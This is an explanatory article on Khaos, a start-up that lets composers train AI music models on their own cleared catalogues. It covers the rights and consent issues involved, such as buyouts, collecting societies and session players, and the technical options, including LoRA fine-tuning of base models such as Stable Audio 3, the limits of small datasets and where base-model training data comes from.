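# Khaos and AI music models owned by composers

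## What Khaos launched and the background to it

Khaos is a London company that lets composers train an artificial intelligence model on their own music, using their own computer, and earn money when other people use the model. Chris Green, a composer who used to run music and audio at the game developer Crytek, launched it in the first week of December 2026. *Former Crytek audio director launches Khaos, giving game composers AI models* (Boucher, 2026), published in the games trade outlet MCV/DEVELOP on 2 December, reported that the company's training tool, the Khaos Workshop, was opening that week to roughly 200 composers on an early-access list. The article is the main public account of the product, and it relays the company's description without testing it.

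Green presents Khaos as an answer to AI music services that, in his words, companies "built on the work of people like me" without asking. His alternative is a composer-owned model: one that a composer trains on their own music and then holds as property. (Khaos is a different business from CHAOS, the music collaboration app for which Young (2026), in *Music collaboration app CHAOS raises £1m ahead of public launch*, reported a funding round that October.)

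### Music models and music rights

A generative music model is a program that produces new music based on patterns in existing recordings or scores. During training, the program adjusts its internal numbers to better predict the music in a large collection. A user can then type a request, such as a minute of slow, tense strings, and the program produces audio that fits both the request and the patterns. CDM's *Music in training sets is the new Spotify Wrapped* describes this as very sophisticated prediction and objects to the industry's habit of calling it "learning" or "intelligence", because the process has little to do with how people make music.

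The collections are usually large. The text-to-music model in *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning* (2025) was trained on 115,000 tracks. A single working composer has nowhere near that many, which is the main technical difficulty with Green's idea.

Copyright law treats a piece of music as both a composition and a recording. The composition is the written work, meaning the melody, harmony and any words. The recording is a captured performance of it. Different people often own them, so a composer may hold the composition while a label or game studio holds the recording. An AI company that wants to train on commercial tracks has to deal with both sets of owners. When the Los Angeles start-up Klay Vision licensed music from Sony, Universal and Warner, it signed with their record companies and with the publishing companies that own the compositions,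 according to *Klay emerges from relative obscurity to announce AI music deals*.

Composers can't individually charge every broadcaster, streaming service and pub that plays their work, so most join a collecting society, which licenses its members' music, collects the fees and pays out royalties. In Britain the society for compositions is PRS for Music, which distributed £836.2 million in 2022, according to its *Written evidence (LLM0071)* to a parliamentary committee.

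PRS pays out that money according to its register of works, and each published work has a writer's share and a publisher's share. A publisher who fails to register a work within three years forfeits its share for that period to the writer, according to PCAM (2025), a British society for people who compose and produce music for advertising, screen and games. Even a registered work can go unpaid, because broadcasters and platforms identify music automatically by matching it against databases of audio fingerprints. A manager from one such database, Soundmouse, told a seminar in March 2026 that works missing from these databases may go undetected (PCAM, 2026).

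Societies also sue on their members' behalf. The Dutch society BumaStemra is suing YourNeuroTune, which supplies businesses with AI-generated music, alleging that this music relies on members' works without permission, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Music Company That Told Businesses They No Longer Need to Pay* (2026).

### How studios commission game music

Royalties matter much less in games than in broadcasting. In a guide for composers that PCAM (2024) published while he was still at Crytek, Green's short answer on how to get royalties from a game was that you don't. PRS does not normally pay royalties on sales of the game itself, apart from an arrangement with Sony for downloaded games, which Green thought was at an early stage.

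A composer can work for a studio as an employee, a contractor or a freelancer, and this largely determines who owns the music. Employees get a salary and security, and the studio owns everything they write in working hours. Green calls this in effect a full buyout, a deal in which the client pays once and takes the rights. Contractors sell their services through their own company, usually at rates 20 to 25% higher than a salary. They can sometimes negotiate a clause that lets them keep copyright and royalties. Freelancers sell or license the music itself. They have the most room to negotiate but pay for their own equipment, musicians and recording sessions.

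Composers ask for money at the start because so little arrives later. In 2024 Green said fees of £1,000 to £2,000 per minute of music were common for big-budget games, and £3,500 was also common for blockbusters. He opens negotiations by offering a licence that covers one named game, on all platforms, and its marketing. The composer then keeps the soundtrack album, and the studio must pay again to use the same music in a sequel.

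Not every client accepts that. PCAM recounts that one composer wrote to its helpdesk about a large games company that wanted a full buyout of the music for a 15-second film, a job the composer had priced at £10,500. Tony Satchell, who answers the helpdesk's questions, replied that composers should never agree to a buyout and that the licence could cover whatever uses the client needed. These negotiations matter to Khaos because composers who have signed away the rights to their music can't use it to train a model.

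### Chris Green before Khaos

Green was born in Shrewsbury in 1984. He took the Tonmeister course at the University of Surrey, a degree that combines music with sound engineering, and then a master's at the Royal College of Music. In 2011 he formed a music company, Blurred Edge, and in 2012 he scored the racing game *Need for Speed: Most Wanted*, according to AdBreakAnthems' *Composer Of The Month* (2013). He also worked in-house for Electronic Arts and Criterion Games on the Harry Potter, Burnout and Need for Speed series, and freelanced on campaigns for the Premier League, BBC Sport and Jaguar, according to *Chris Green*, a profile by the MAS Awards, an advertising music prize that he judged. He joined Crytek as Director of Music and Audio in 2021.

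Boucher lists the soundtrack to *Hunt: Showdown*, a Crytek shooter set in the Louisiana bayou of the 1800s, first among Green's credits, "with Port Sulphur Band". The band is a fictional group in the game, and its music had been streamed more than 67 million times according to Crytek's *Developer Insight* (2024). Around the time of the second album, NME's *Meet Port Sulphur Band* attributed most of the work to two other Crytek staff, the narrative designer Nicolette Stewart and the audio designer Dominik Zingler. Green directed the department they worked with, so the credit is shared.

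The band also illustrates the ownership problem. Crytek employees make its music in-house, according to Light in the Attic's listing for a vinyl release of *The Devil's Fee*. If their contracts follow the pattern in Green's guide, Crytek owns the songs, and the people who wrote them couldn't train a model on them without the studio's permission.

Khaos came out of campaigning as much as out of game audio. Green sits on PCAM's committee, where he covers interactive and AI music. On 26 November 2025, he told a meeting of the all-party group on intellectual property in the Houses of Parliament that musicians and rights holders should own AI models, rather than multinational companies. He said small training sets would be more efficient than the huge ones now in use and would make it far easier to trace who owned the original music. He added that much of the underlying technology is academic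 open-source code, so anyone with the knowledge could in theory train a model on their own data. The efficiency claim is the most doubtful of these, because PCAM's published summary of the speech does not name the recent academic research he cited for it.

In March 2026 the British government declined to go ahead with a copyright exception that would have let AI companies train on protected works without permission. Green had lobbied against the exception for more than a year, and in a statement that PCAM (2026) sent to members he called the decision a turning point.

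The next month, Green (2026) wrote about Suno, the best-known service for generating songs from a text prompt. In *They Didn’t Own the Music Used to Create the Platform*, he accused the company of building its product on musicians' work without permission or payment. He also warned about its terms, under which anyone who uploads a lyric or melody gives Suno a perpetual and irrevocable licence to train on it. He saw Suno's Personas feature as, in effect, a model tuned to one user's data and identity, and asked readers whether they wouldn't rather create and own that model themselves.

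Suno settled with Warner Music in late 2025, and in September 2026 it released its v6 models in partnership with Warner, BMG and Believe and said it would retire its older models, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music, BMG* (2026). Green notes that the licensing deals made by that spring had paid nothing directly to independent artists.

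By then he already had a product in mind. PCAM billed him as "Founder of Khaos" at its March seminar, and on 27 April he told its committee that he planned an app, built on an open-source foundation model, that would let anyone train their own AI on their own computer. A foundation model, or base model, has already been trained on a large body of music, and others can adapt it. He planned to give the app away and expected it to be ready in two or three months (PCAM), but it took a little over seven.

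At the launch Green said of the lawsuits against AI companies that "they are being won", but that a ruling gives composers nothing to use in their day-to-day work. The first claim has some support. Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026) reported that in September 2026 a US appeals court upheld a ruling that an AI company's copying of protected material for training data was not fair use, the American defence for unlicensed copying. The information company Thomson Reuters won the case, which concerned legal texts rather than music. American record labels and music publishers backed it because they wanted the precedent.

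### From a composer's catalogue to a client's request

The platform has two parts. To see how they fit together, suppose a composer has scored several small games and kept her rights.

A composer starts in the Workshop, which is free and runs on her own machine. She may only put in music that she owns and has cleared, and every writer and performer on those tracks must receive a written request. She trains the model and owns it.

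She then offers it through the Listening Space, where fans and clients pay to use a composer's model within limits the composer sets. A studio that already has a cue of hers might want it 90 seconds longer, or sparser, or without the piano. The studio pays for what it uses. Khaos logs the output and adds a watermark, an inaudible signal that lets software later identify the audio's source. It also estimates which of her tracks shaped the result. The company reports that, in its own tests, it assigned 87p to 90p of every £1 to the correct track. Khaos takes at most 10% of the payment, and the rest goes to the writers and performers behind those tracks.

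She can also finish the music herself before delivering it. The company says the track then remains a human-authored work, so she can register it with a collecting society and give the client her normal warranties, the contractual promises that the music is hers to sell. Green's commercial pitch is based on jobs like this in games, screen and production work, which often come with a short deadline and a small budget. He thinks composers are losing this work to generic AI music. With her own model, she could offer a cheaper tier in her own sound.

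The Workshop opened in December. Boucher describes the Listening Space in the present tense but gives no opening date, prices or example of a composer whose model clients can already hire. Labels, publishers and production music libraries can also commission a Khaos site under their own brand for a fixed fee. Green has talked to game developers, and to makers of the audio software that games use, about models that would generate music live during play, but the company calls this a direction and does not offer it yet. For now, a studio gets music made with consent and a record of where it came from.

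Before Khaos, Delphos, a start-up founded by Roman Tolchenov and his son Ilya, let musicians build a personal generator, called a Soundworld, and open it to other creators, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Startup Delphos enables creators to make their own AI music generators*. Delphos asked musicians to upload their stems, the separate recorded parts of a track. Khaos differs mainly in training the model on the composer's own computer, so the music need not leave it.

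### The people and organisations around the company

Green has funded Khaos with his own capital. He works with two academics at the Creative Computing Institute of the University of the Arts London (UAL). Mick Grierson, a professor who co-founded the institute in 2018, applies machine learning and signal processing to making sound and images (Right Click Save, *Mick Grierson*, 2025). Phoenix Perry has worked on the ethics of this kind of tool in practice, as one of the five people behind a UAL exhibition (Bryan-Kinns, Fiebrink and colleagues, *Responsible AI Music Artistic Mini-Projects*, 2024). Boucher says only that Green "works with" them, which could mean they do anything from giving occasional advice to running the experiments. It does not make the university a partner.

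Khaos's relationship with PRS for Music has changed quickly. In late April 2026 Green's attempts to interest people at the society had, by PCAM's account, "largely fallen on deaf ears", and a spoken invitation to join its AI committee had not yet led to anything. By December Khaos was calling PRS its official partner, though formal terms were still being finalised. Until those terms are settled, outsiders cannot tell whether PRS has agreed to register tracks that composers make with Khaos, to handle payments, or only to recommend the tool to its members.

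CISAC, the international body of collecting societies, has signed a letter of support. This is a weaker commitment than a partnership, and it does not bind the member societies that license music and pay royalties. Khaos also promises money to performers, whose rights are in recordings, while PRS handles compositions. Boucher names no partner for recordings.

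## Which music a composer may train on

Khaos's rule that composers may train only on music they own and have cleared is harder to meet than it sounds, because half a dozen people and companies can have rights in a single track. Boucher describes written requests to writers and performers, but clearing a track also requires permission from any other rights holders. These can include the studio that commissioned the music, a publisher, the owner of the recording and the makers of any sampled sounds. A written request isn't enough without a yes, so a composer who emails her violinist and gets no reply still doesn't have permission.

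Permission matters because training begins with copying the audio files, and the copyright owner controls who may copy a work. A House of Lords committee that examined AI and copyright described training as making "perfect digital copies", a description that the MPA, the British music publishers' association, welcomed in March 2026. PRS for Music (2025) similarly tells developers in its AI policy to get authorisation before they train on music. If a studio owns a composer's score, she needs the studio's permission to train on it, even though she wrote it.

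### Why studios own so many game scores

A salaried composer's work belongs to the studio, but a freelancer in Britain owns her music until she signs it away in writing. American contracts often label a commissioned score a "work made for hire", which makes the client its legal author and its owner from the moment it exists. *Can Video Game Composers Get Royalties?* (Schmidt, 2019) put most game music in this category. *Level Up* (2021), Clifford Chance's legal guide to the games industry, advises studios to make sure their agreements transfer whatever an employee or contractor creates.

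A buyout has the same result, except that the composer starts with the rights and gives them up. The European composers' alliance ECSA distinguishes this from a simple lump sum, which is also a single payment but leaves the composer some rights. So a composer who was paid once for a score has to check the contract to find out whether she still owns it. In ECSA's 2023 consultation, 47% of composers for film, television and other audiovisual work named buyouts as one of the main obstacles to fair pay. British organisations have campaigned against buyouts too, though the campaign reported in *Ivors Academy and Musicians’ Union launch campaign against buyouts* (Cooke, 2021) concerned television, film and advertising.

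The Australian screen composers' guild, AGSC, warns that a buyout is irrevocable, applies worldwide and lasts as long as the copyright does. The composer also loses any say in how the client uses the music. A studio could therefore train its own model on a score it had bought out, subject to the performers' rights.

Some contracts let the composer keep part of the income but not the rights to the music. Schmidt offers a sample clause for work-for-hire deals that reserves the whole writer's share of performance royalties for the composer. This would earn her money if a television programme later used the score, but it wouldn't give her the right to train a model on it. Green says studios will sometimes give up album and live rights they don't plan to use. Those rights probably don't cover training either, but a studio willing to give them up might also agree to a training clause. Green's preferred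 deal, a licence for one named game, leaves the composer in a much better position because she keeps the copyright.

A composer's best-known scores are likely to be the hardest to train on, because big studios often have salaried music staff and enough bargaining power to insist on full ownership. Schmidt describes a European games company that paid him for a score, then dropped it after learning that he belonged to a performing rights society. The company has since had salaried employees write all its music.

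### Everyone else with rights in the track

Even if no studio owns the music, a co-writer may share the copyright. British law requires a licence from all the joint owners, so one co-writer can block a track from being used for training.

A publisher may also control the composition. In *How to… get into writing videogame scores* (Awbi, 2016), the media lawyer Lance Phillips advised composers to check whether they can grant the rights a client wants. A publishing deal may cover their old music and future commissions, in which case the client has to negotiate with the publisher. The advice also applies to a composer who wants those rights for herself.

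The recording has its own copyright, separate from the composition's. In Britain its first owner is whoever arranged for the recording to be made, which means the composer if she recorded at home and usually the studio or label if it booked an orchestra. One contract can transfer both copyrights. Arts Law's *Music Commission Agreement for Games*, an Australian template, requires the composer to deliver a finished recording along with the composition. A composer who kept the rights to the composition but not the recording can make a new recording and train on that, unless her contract forbids it.

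Session players have rights separate from copyright. A British performer must consent before anyone records her performance or copies the recording. She can transfer the copying right in a signed document. If a violinist has transferred hers to the composer, the composer may already have all the legal permission needed, in which case Khaos's written request goes further than the law. If the violinist agreed only to let the composer use her playing in a particular game, the composer has to ask her for further permission.

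Union agreements for game sessions are a poor basis for assuming that musicians consent to AI training. The scope clause in the American Federation of Musicians (2024) agreement covers music for consoles, online and mobile games, cloud gaming and platforms like Twitch, but does not mention AI models. The British Equity Collecting Society (BECS), which represents audiovisual performers, has said that AI companies need express prior authorisation to train on its members' performances, according to Creative Industries News' *BECS notifies AI companies that it has exercised an opt-out*. BECS was using an opt-out in European Union law, so its notice is better evidence of what performers want than of what British law requires for session musicians.

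Sampled instruments may be the most common problem. Many composers build scores from libraries of recorded notes and phrases, which they license rather than own. A licence to use sampled strings in a finished cue doesn't necessarily allow the composer to train a model on that cue. The library's maker has good reason to refuse permission for training, because a model that generates convincing strings could replace the library. Khaos has not said how it treats tracks made with sampled instruments.

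### What PRS and MCPS members have already signed over

British composers who belong to a collecting society have already given it control of some rights. A member of the Performing Right Society (PRS) assigns it the performing right, which is the right to perform a work in public or communicate it to the public, for instance by broadcasting or streaming. Writers also assign the right to record music they composed for a film on that film's soundtrack. The society's *Memorandum and Articles of Association* (2024) contain both provisions and allow its Members' Council to add other rights later. Members can exclude certain rights and countries when they join, according to PRS for Music's *Terms and conditions*. The possible exclusions listed in the articles include rights that arise from new technology or changes in the law.

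Neither of the assigned rights covers copying a file to train a model, so on a plain reading, PRS membership doesn't stop a composer from training on music she otherwise owns. But PRS says in its AI policy that providing an AI service to users involves acts beyond training that also need authorisation. If a model's output contained a recognisable part of a registered work and a client broadcast it, PRS would control that use, because its articles bar members from exercising the rights it administers for them. In the policy, PRS also warns members against tools whose terms make them transfer or sub-license rights, which they can't do without its written consent. The policy doesn't address members who train models on their own catalogues. The agreement that Khaos is still negotiating with PRS would be the obvious place to settle this.

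PRS also forbids members to sign any contract to write music, including one with an employer, unless it reserves the society's rights. This should keep the performing right out of any buyout. But clients press composers to sign contracts that undermine this protection, according to a warning in the Musicians' Union's magazine, The Musicians (2020). Even where the protection holds, it does little for a composer who wants to use Khaos, because she can collect PRS royalties for decades on a score that a studio owns and that she can't train on.

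A separate society, MCPS, licenses the copying of music. Under its membership agreement, members keep their copyright but appoint MCPS as their sole agent for licensing recordings of their works "in any manner or media now known or hereafter invented". The definition of a recording includes any copy from which someone could produce the sound of the work, so an audio file in a training folder seems to qualify. Members promise not to grant these licences themselves, although they can take back part of that power on three months' notice.

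Training on her own computer gives a composer an advantage, because she isn't licensing anyone when she copies her own work at home. If she sent the same files to a company to train on its servers, she would probably be granting a licence, and MCPS might be the only body entitled to grant it. For the same reason, a co-writer who agrees to the training by email may be offering permission that only MCPS or a publisher can give. MCPS's *Annex Relating to Artificial Intelligence & False Registrations* (2024) deals with registering AI-generated works and doesn't cover training.

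PRS also encourages members to choose AI tools whose makers can show permission from all the rightsholders whose works they used. If a composer's model starts from a base model, that means permission for the music the base model was trained on as well, which she cannot clear herself.

### An invented catalogue of 60 tracks

Suppose a composer has 60 finished tracks of about three minutes each, or about three hours of music. Studios own 35 of the tracks, including the two scores she is known for. She wrote 20 of those 35 as an employee of one developer and sold the other 15 under full buyouts.

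Another ten tracks need someone else's consent. She wrote four with a friend, four feature session players whose consent covers only the original game, and a publisher controls the last two. She wrote, played and recorded the remaining 15 alone, with no client and no borrowed sounds.

She can start with those 15, which come to 45 minutes. If everyone agrees to the other ten, she has 25 tracks and 75 minutes. That is less than half her catalogue, and it leaves out the music clients are most likely to ask for. She might do best to approach her old employer first, because one agreement covering those 20 tracks could add as much as an hour. Even 75 minutes is tiny by research standards. The model in *Large scale training data attribution* (2026) trained on about 4,356 hours, nearly 3,500 times as much.

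### What a written consent should say

Musicians' organisations agree on the principle of consent. The ISM, a British professional body, put "consent first" at the top of the AI framework that Complete Music Update (2026) described in January. *AIM Ireland and other Industry bodies call for consent* (Cunningham, 2026) reports that 29 songwriters' organisations signed a letter in June asking for consent in AI deals. A musician who has been given a consent form needs more detail than this principle provides.

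The music licensing company Audiosocket, for example, allows an artist's music to be used to train AI models only if the artist opts in, according to its *Generative AI Addendum FAQ*. Artists who opt in also allow commercial use of the output, without approving each use. Audiosocket pays them a share of revenue because it wanted to avoid one-off buyouts. Anyone who wants to generate content with an artist's name, likeness or voice needs a separate agreement.

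A request for a Khaos model can be narrower, since it concerns one composer. It should list the tracks and say what the model is for. A cellist might be happy for the composer to sketch with the model but object to strangers hiring it through the Listening Space. A singer should be asked separately whether the model may imitate her voice. The request should also state the performer's share of any income, how long the permission lasts, and what happens to it if the composer dies. A fixed term of a few years, renewable only if the performer agrees, would be safer for her than permission for the life of the copyright.

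Terms for withdrawing consent are harder to draft. The law firm CMS has suggested that AI licences may come to let rights holders revoke permission. Ordinary music licensing already allows a form of withdrawal. A member can leave MCPS on six months' notice after the first year, but licences it has already granted stay valid. A performer's consent could work similarly. Once she gave notice, the composer would stop training on her playing and retire the current model by an agreed date, but clients would keep the cues they had already bought.

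### Checking consent and taking it back

Khaos has not explained how it checks that a composer has these permissions. Training at home makes checking harder, because the company can't listen to music that never leaves her machine. The Workshop could ask for signed forms without the audio, or fingerprint each file locally and compare the result with a database of commercial recordings. A match would flag a released track but wouldn't reveal a private buyout contract or an uncredited viola player. PRS's database would help identify co-writers and publishers, since the society may disclose a registered work's interested parties to authorised members.

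PRS has a similar problem with registrations and admits that it can't check them all. It makes members solely responsible for accuracy and requires a reasonable and honest belief in what they register. It also looks for suspicious patterns, and it can reclaim royalties and impose further penalties. Khaos could do the same, but it would have little power over someone who trains a model in the Workshop and never offers it to anyone. The Listening Space is a better place to check, because a composer who wants to be paid there has a reason to provide her paperwork.

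If the cellist gives consent and later withdraws it, deleting her audio isn't enough, because training has already changed the model's weights, the numbers it uses to produce music. Researchers have methods that adjust a trained model to reduce the influence of a chosen example, so Isabelle Doran of the Association of Photographers overstated the problem when she told peers in November 2025 that "Machines cannot yet unlearn" (House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2025). She was speaking about image models. These methods can also damage what the model learned from everything else, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Large scale training data attribution* describes a technique for limiting the damage, but it uses unlearning to measure a track's influence, not to honour a performer's withdrawal.

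A composer with a small model can more simply delete the trained version, remove the cellist's tracks and train again from the same starting point. If the invented composer lost all four tracks with session players, her 75 minutes would fall to 63. She would also have to make sure nobody kept a copy of the old model, including on the Listening Space. Retraining can't withdraw music the old model has already made. A cue in a released game will stay there, and the cellist should know that before she signs.

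## Training a model on one composer's catalogue

The invented composer's 75 minutes of cleared music is enough to adapt an existing audio model, but far too little to train a good one from scratch. So her model will probably be built on a much larger one that somebody else trained on other people's recordings. That complicates Khaos's promise that composers train only on music they own.

### How an audio model makes sound

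A digital recording is a long list of numbers. CD-quality stereo has 44,100 measurements a second in each of two channels, so a three-minute cue contains nearly 16 million. Early neural networks generated audio one measurement at a time, as Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans explain in *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026). This was far too slow for whole pieces of music.

Current models work on a compressed version instead, produced by a pair of networks called an autoencoder. The encoder turns a recording into a short numerical code, and the decoder turns the code back into sound. Developers train the two together until the decoder's output closely matches the original. MP3 also compresses music, but it uses rules written by engineers rather than learned from recordings.

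Stable Audio 3, a family of models that the British company Stability AI released in May 2026, is a good example because its makers published a lot about it. In *Stable Audio 3*, Evans, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe an autoencoder that encodes each stretch of 4,096 measurements as a single step. A second of music becomes about 11 steps. Each step holds 256 numbers, and the recording shrinks about 32-fold.

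A second network, the generator, then produces new codes for the decoder to turn into sound. Modrzejewski and colleagues sort most current systems into two families by how the generator does this. In one, the autoencoder rounds its code to entries from a fixed list, called tokens, and the generator predicts each token from the ones before it, much as a chatbot predicts text. MusicGen, which Meta released in 2023, works this way. In the other, called latent diffusion, the generator starts with random noise and removes it until a plausible code is left. Stable Audio 3 belongs to this family.

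Its basic training method is called flow matching. The developers mix a real piece of music with noise and train the generator to predict the difference between the two:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert v_\theta(x_t, t, c) - (\epsilon - x_0)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

- $x_0$ is the code of a real recording, and $\epsilon$ is random noise of the same size.
- $t$ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much noise goes into the mixture $x_t$. At 0 the mixture is pure music and at 1 it is pure noise.
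- $c$ is any other information the network receives, such as a text description and the length of the piece.
- $v_\theta$ is the network's prediction, and $\theta$ stands for its weights.
- $\epsilon - x_0$ is the right answer, the direction from the music to the noise.
- $L$ is the loss, or error. The double bars and the square add up the squared errors across all the numbers in the code, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages the result over many recordings, noise samples and values of $t$.

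Suppose one number in the code is 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and $t$ is 0.25. The mixture is then 0.5, and the network should predict −1.2. Subtracting $t$ times that prediction from the mixture recovers the original number, since 0.5 − 0.25 × (−1.2) = 0.8. Training adjusts the weights after each batch of examples to make the network's predictions more accurate.

To make new music, the program starts with pure noise and applies the network's predictions in small steps. The basic Stable Audio 3 models take 50 steps, and further training cuts this to eight. The full loss is slightly more complicated than the one above because the models also learn to fill gaps. In a fifth of the training examples, they receive part of a recording and generate the rest.

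Gap-filling is directly relevant to the jobs Green has in mind for Khaos. A model trained to fill gaps can make a cue 90 seconds longer by continuing it. Removing the piano is harder, because the piano plays at the same time as everything else. Evans and colleagues left out editing by instruction, noting that it typically needs training recordings split into stems.

### Why 75 minutes is so little

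The composer has 25 tracks, which total 75 minutes. Meta trained MusicGen on about 20,000 hours of music, about 16,000 times as much. The two larger Stable Audio 3 models were trained on nearly 1.3 million recordings, including sound effects.

A generator needs all that data because it has to learn much more than a style, including how a plucked string fades, how a drum sounds in a large room and how one chord leads to another. If it takes text prompts, it also needs enough labelled music to connect words with sounds. Her 25 tracks might include only two that listeners would call tense, which is too few for the network to learn whether the word refers to the harmony, the tempo or the low strings they share.

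### Training a small model from scratch

Composers can work around the shortage by training a small generator and expecting less of it. CoDiCodec-Flow, an open-source program, trains a generator on a musician's own recordings and improvises continuations of any sound it receives. The artist Moisés Horta Valenzuela taught an online workshop on the program in June 2026, and the Dutch-based project's partners documented the workshop in AIxDESIGN's *Audio Flows*.

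Workshop participants needed 20 to 60 minutes of audio. They could train the model on a recent Mac, a PC with a graphics processor (GPU), or Google's servers. According to AIxDESIGN, the organisers warned that the model "won't be production-quality after one workshop", though people would hear their own music start to emerge from the noise. The session lasted two hours, so it shows little about how good the model would become after days of training.

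A second program, *0MGE*, cuts recordings into millions of tiny grains and trains a network to arrange them into new sounds. Its published version used 2,389 tracks by one act, or about 48 hours of music, which is 38 times what the invented composer has. It produces drones, textures and atmospheres, but it was designed to, so this doesn't prove that 48 hours is too little for melody. Still, a composer who wants a 90-second battle cue with a clear theme couldn't rely on either program.

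### Adapting a base model

Fine-tuning a base model is more practical, but retraining all its weights takes a lot of memory. In *Add details on fine-tuning*, a discussion thread about an earlier Stability model, one user reported that a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory wasn't enough.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids this by leaving the original weights alone and training a small add-on. The weights in each layer of a network form a large grid of numbers, $W$. According to *LoRA in Stable Audio 3*, the add-on changes that grid as follows:

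$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

$A$ and $B$ are two narrow grids whose product is the same size as $W$. The rank, $r$, sets how narrow they are, and $\alpha$ scales their product. Only $A$ and $B$ change during training. $B$ starts as all zeros, so the model initially behaves exactly like the base model.

A 1,536 by 1,536 grid has about 2.4 million weights. At the default rank of 16, its add-on has about 49,000, or 2% as many.

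Pinokio, a site for installing AI programs, has a guide to Underfit, which trains these add-ons for Stable Audio 3 on a home computer. The guide recommends at least 10 minutes of audio in a consistent style, preferably 30 or more. The invented composer could meet that with the 45 minutes she made alone. Underfit needs an NVIDIA graphics card, ideally with 16 gigabytes of memory, though 8 can work. Such cards are common in gaming PCs, but composers who work on Macs can't use Underfit.

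The variety of a composer's catalogue may be a bigger obstacle than its size. A game composer's catalogue might contain battle music, menu loops and quiet ambient cues, and according to the guide, a mixed collection usually trains worse than a focused one. The composer could train a separate add-on for each kind of music and blend them in Stable Audio 3, which can load several at once and adjust the strength of each.

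Training times are less well documented. *ACE-Step 1.5 · 815M DiT LoRA Fine-Tuning Docker · Serverless*, developer's notes for a different open model, estimates four hours for 50 tracks and eight hours for 100 on an A100, a data-centre GPU. At that rate, 25 tracks would take about two hours, and probably several times longer on a home computer. *same l decoder lora*, which describes an add-on for Stable Audio 3's decoder, reports 2.9 seconds per training step on a desktop AI machine. The version chosen was saved after 2,000 steps, or about 97 minutes. This is only a rough guide, because the add-on doesn't modify the generator.

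A composer without suitable hardware could pay for training on a service such as fal, which returns the finished add-on as a file. But she would have to upload her recordings to the service, so she would lose the legal advantage of copying her own work at home.

A panel of 14 listeners gave the medium Stable Audio 3 model 4.2 out of 5 overall and 4.15 for musicality, and gave the small music model 3.2 and 3.15. These scores are for the base models. Fine-tuning on 75 minutes could make the result better or worse, and Pinokio's guide tells users to judge by ear. The gap in scores matters for Khaos because the small model is the easiest to run on a laptop. It needs about 2.4 gigabytes of memory to generate two minutes of music, while the medium model needs 6.5.

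Musicians can already train a model on their own recordings without a new company. Azimi's *Fragmenta* describes a free desktop app that prepares the recordings, trains an add-on for Stable Audio 3 and generates music with it. The app requires no coding and runs offline after installation, so the recordings stay on the musician's device. Khaos will therefore have to stand out through its consent checks, records and payments.

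### Generating notes instead of sound

A composer could also train a model to write only the notes, then produce the sound with her usual instruments. Notes take up much less space than audio, and she can edit them one at a time. If a client wants a cue without the piano, she can delete the piano part.

Data is still generally scarce, however, so the usual solution is again to start with a base model. *From One-Shot Generation to Incremental Music Composition* (2026) started with Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose language model from Meta, and used LoRA to train it to write and revise tunes in ABC notation, which represents music as text. The researchers tested it on 500 dialogues in which it had to write a melody and then make changes, such as filling a gap, adding chords or moving the tune to another key. The comparison music came from IrishMan, a collection of Irish tunes, which are very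 different from an orchestral game score.

Llama's 8 billion weights take up about 16 gigabytes at the usual precision, so training it on scores is not necessarily easier for a home computer than training a model on audio. Training time would depend on how many scores the composer had and how she wrote them down. The finished notes also need a convincing performance, since software that plays every note exactly on the beat at the same volume sounds mechanical.

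If she trains the model on her scores instead of her recordings, she doesn't need permission from the session players or the owner of the recording, so the four tracks that feature session players would become available immediately. She would still need her co-writer's agreement, and a studio that owns the composition could still refuse. The model also wouldn't capture her full sound, which may be what clients value most, because that sound depends on performance and production as well as notes.

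### Whose music is in the model

Khaos has not said which of these approaches the Workshop uses. The best clue is still Green's plan from April to build on an open-source foundation model. Given the evidence on how much data training needs, that is the most likely choice for a tool meant to produce usable cues.

If Khaos did build on an existing model, Boucher's statement that each model is trained only on music the composer owns and has cleared would be true of the add-on but not of the complete model. Stable Audio 3's software shows the difference, because a user can turn an add-on's strength down to zero and still have a working music generator with none of the composer's music in it.

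It would also limit what owning a model "outright" could mean. The file she saves after LoRA training contains only the add-on, which is useless without the base model. She could own that file and still need someone else's licence to run it. According to Music Hackspace's *Generate music with Stable Audio 3.0*, Stability's licence lets people sell what they make with Stable Audio 3 and is free for anyone with less than a million dollars in revenue. If Khaos used Stable Audio 3 and its revenue passed that threshold, it would presumably have to negotiate its own licence terms.

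The base model would then determine how far Khaos could honestly distance itself from the companies Green criticises. Stable Audio 3 is one of the more defensible options. Its developers used 806,284 recordings licensed from AudioSparx, a music and sound-effects library, and 472,618 from Freesound, a site where people share recordings under Creative Commons licences. They also searched the Freesound material for music and had a specialist company check it for copyrighted content.

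Even so, a licence from a library doesn't show that each musician in it agreed to AI training. Modrzejewski and colleagues argue more generally that commercial deals don't establish that musicians consented or received fair pay. Green's complaint about AI music was that "nobody asked us", and some AudioSparx composers might say the same about a Khaos model built on their work. Khaos could address much of this concern by naming its base model and explaining how the musicians whose work trained it gave permission.

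Training the generator from scratch doesn't fully solve the problem, because the autoencoder has its own training data. A Sony research laboratory trained CoDiCodec, the autoencoder used in CoDiCodec-Flow, on about 20,000 hours of music it hasn't identified. A musician who trains a generator on an hour of her own work is therefore still using a network trained on other people's music. Stability AI trained both the autoencoder and the generator in an earlier model on the same 486,492 recordings, according to its *Stable Audio Open 1.0*.

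A participant in the CoDiCodec-Flow workshop asked about the undisclosed data. Horta Valenzuela replied that the network isn't a database, and that recovering a training recording would mean guessing dozens or hundreds of numbers correctly at the same time, which he called statistically impossible. Random guessing would fail, but a generator doesn't guess at random. It is built to find codes that sound like music. His answer also addresses only whether the recordings can be recovered, and a musician might object to their use even if they can't.

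An autoencoder is probably a less serious concern than a base generator. It is designed to reproduce any recording it receives, including music that wasn't in its training data, so it contributes little to what a new piece sounds like, while a base generator contributes melodies, harmony and arrangement.

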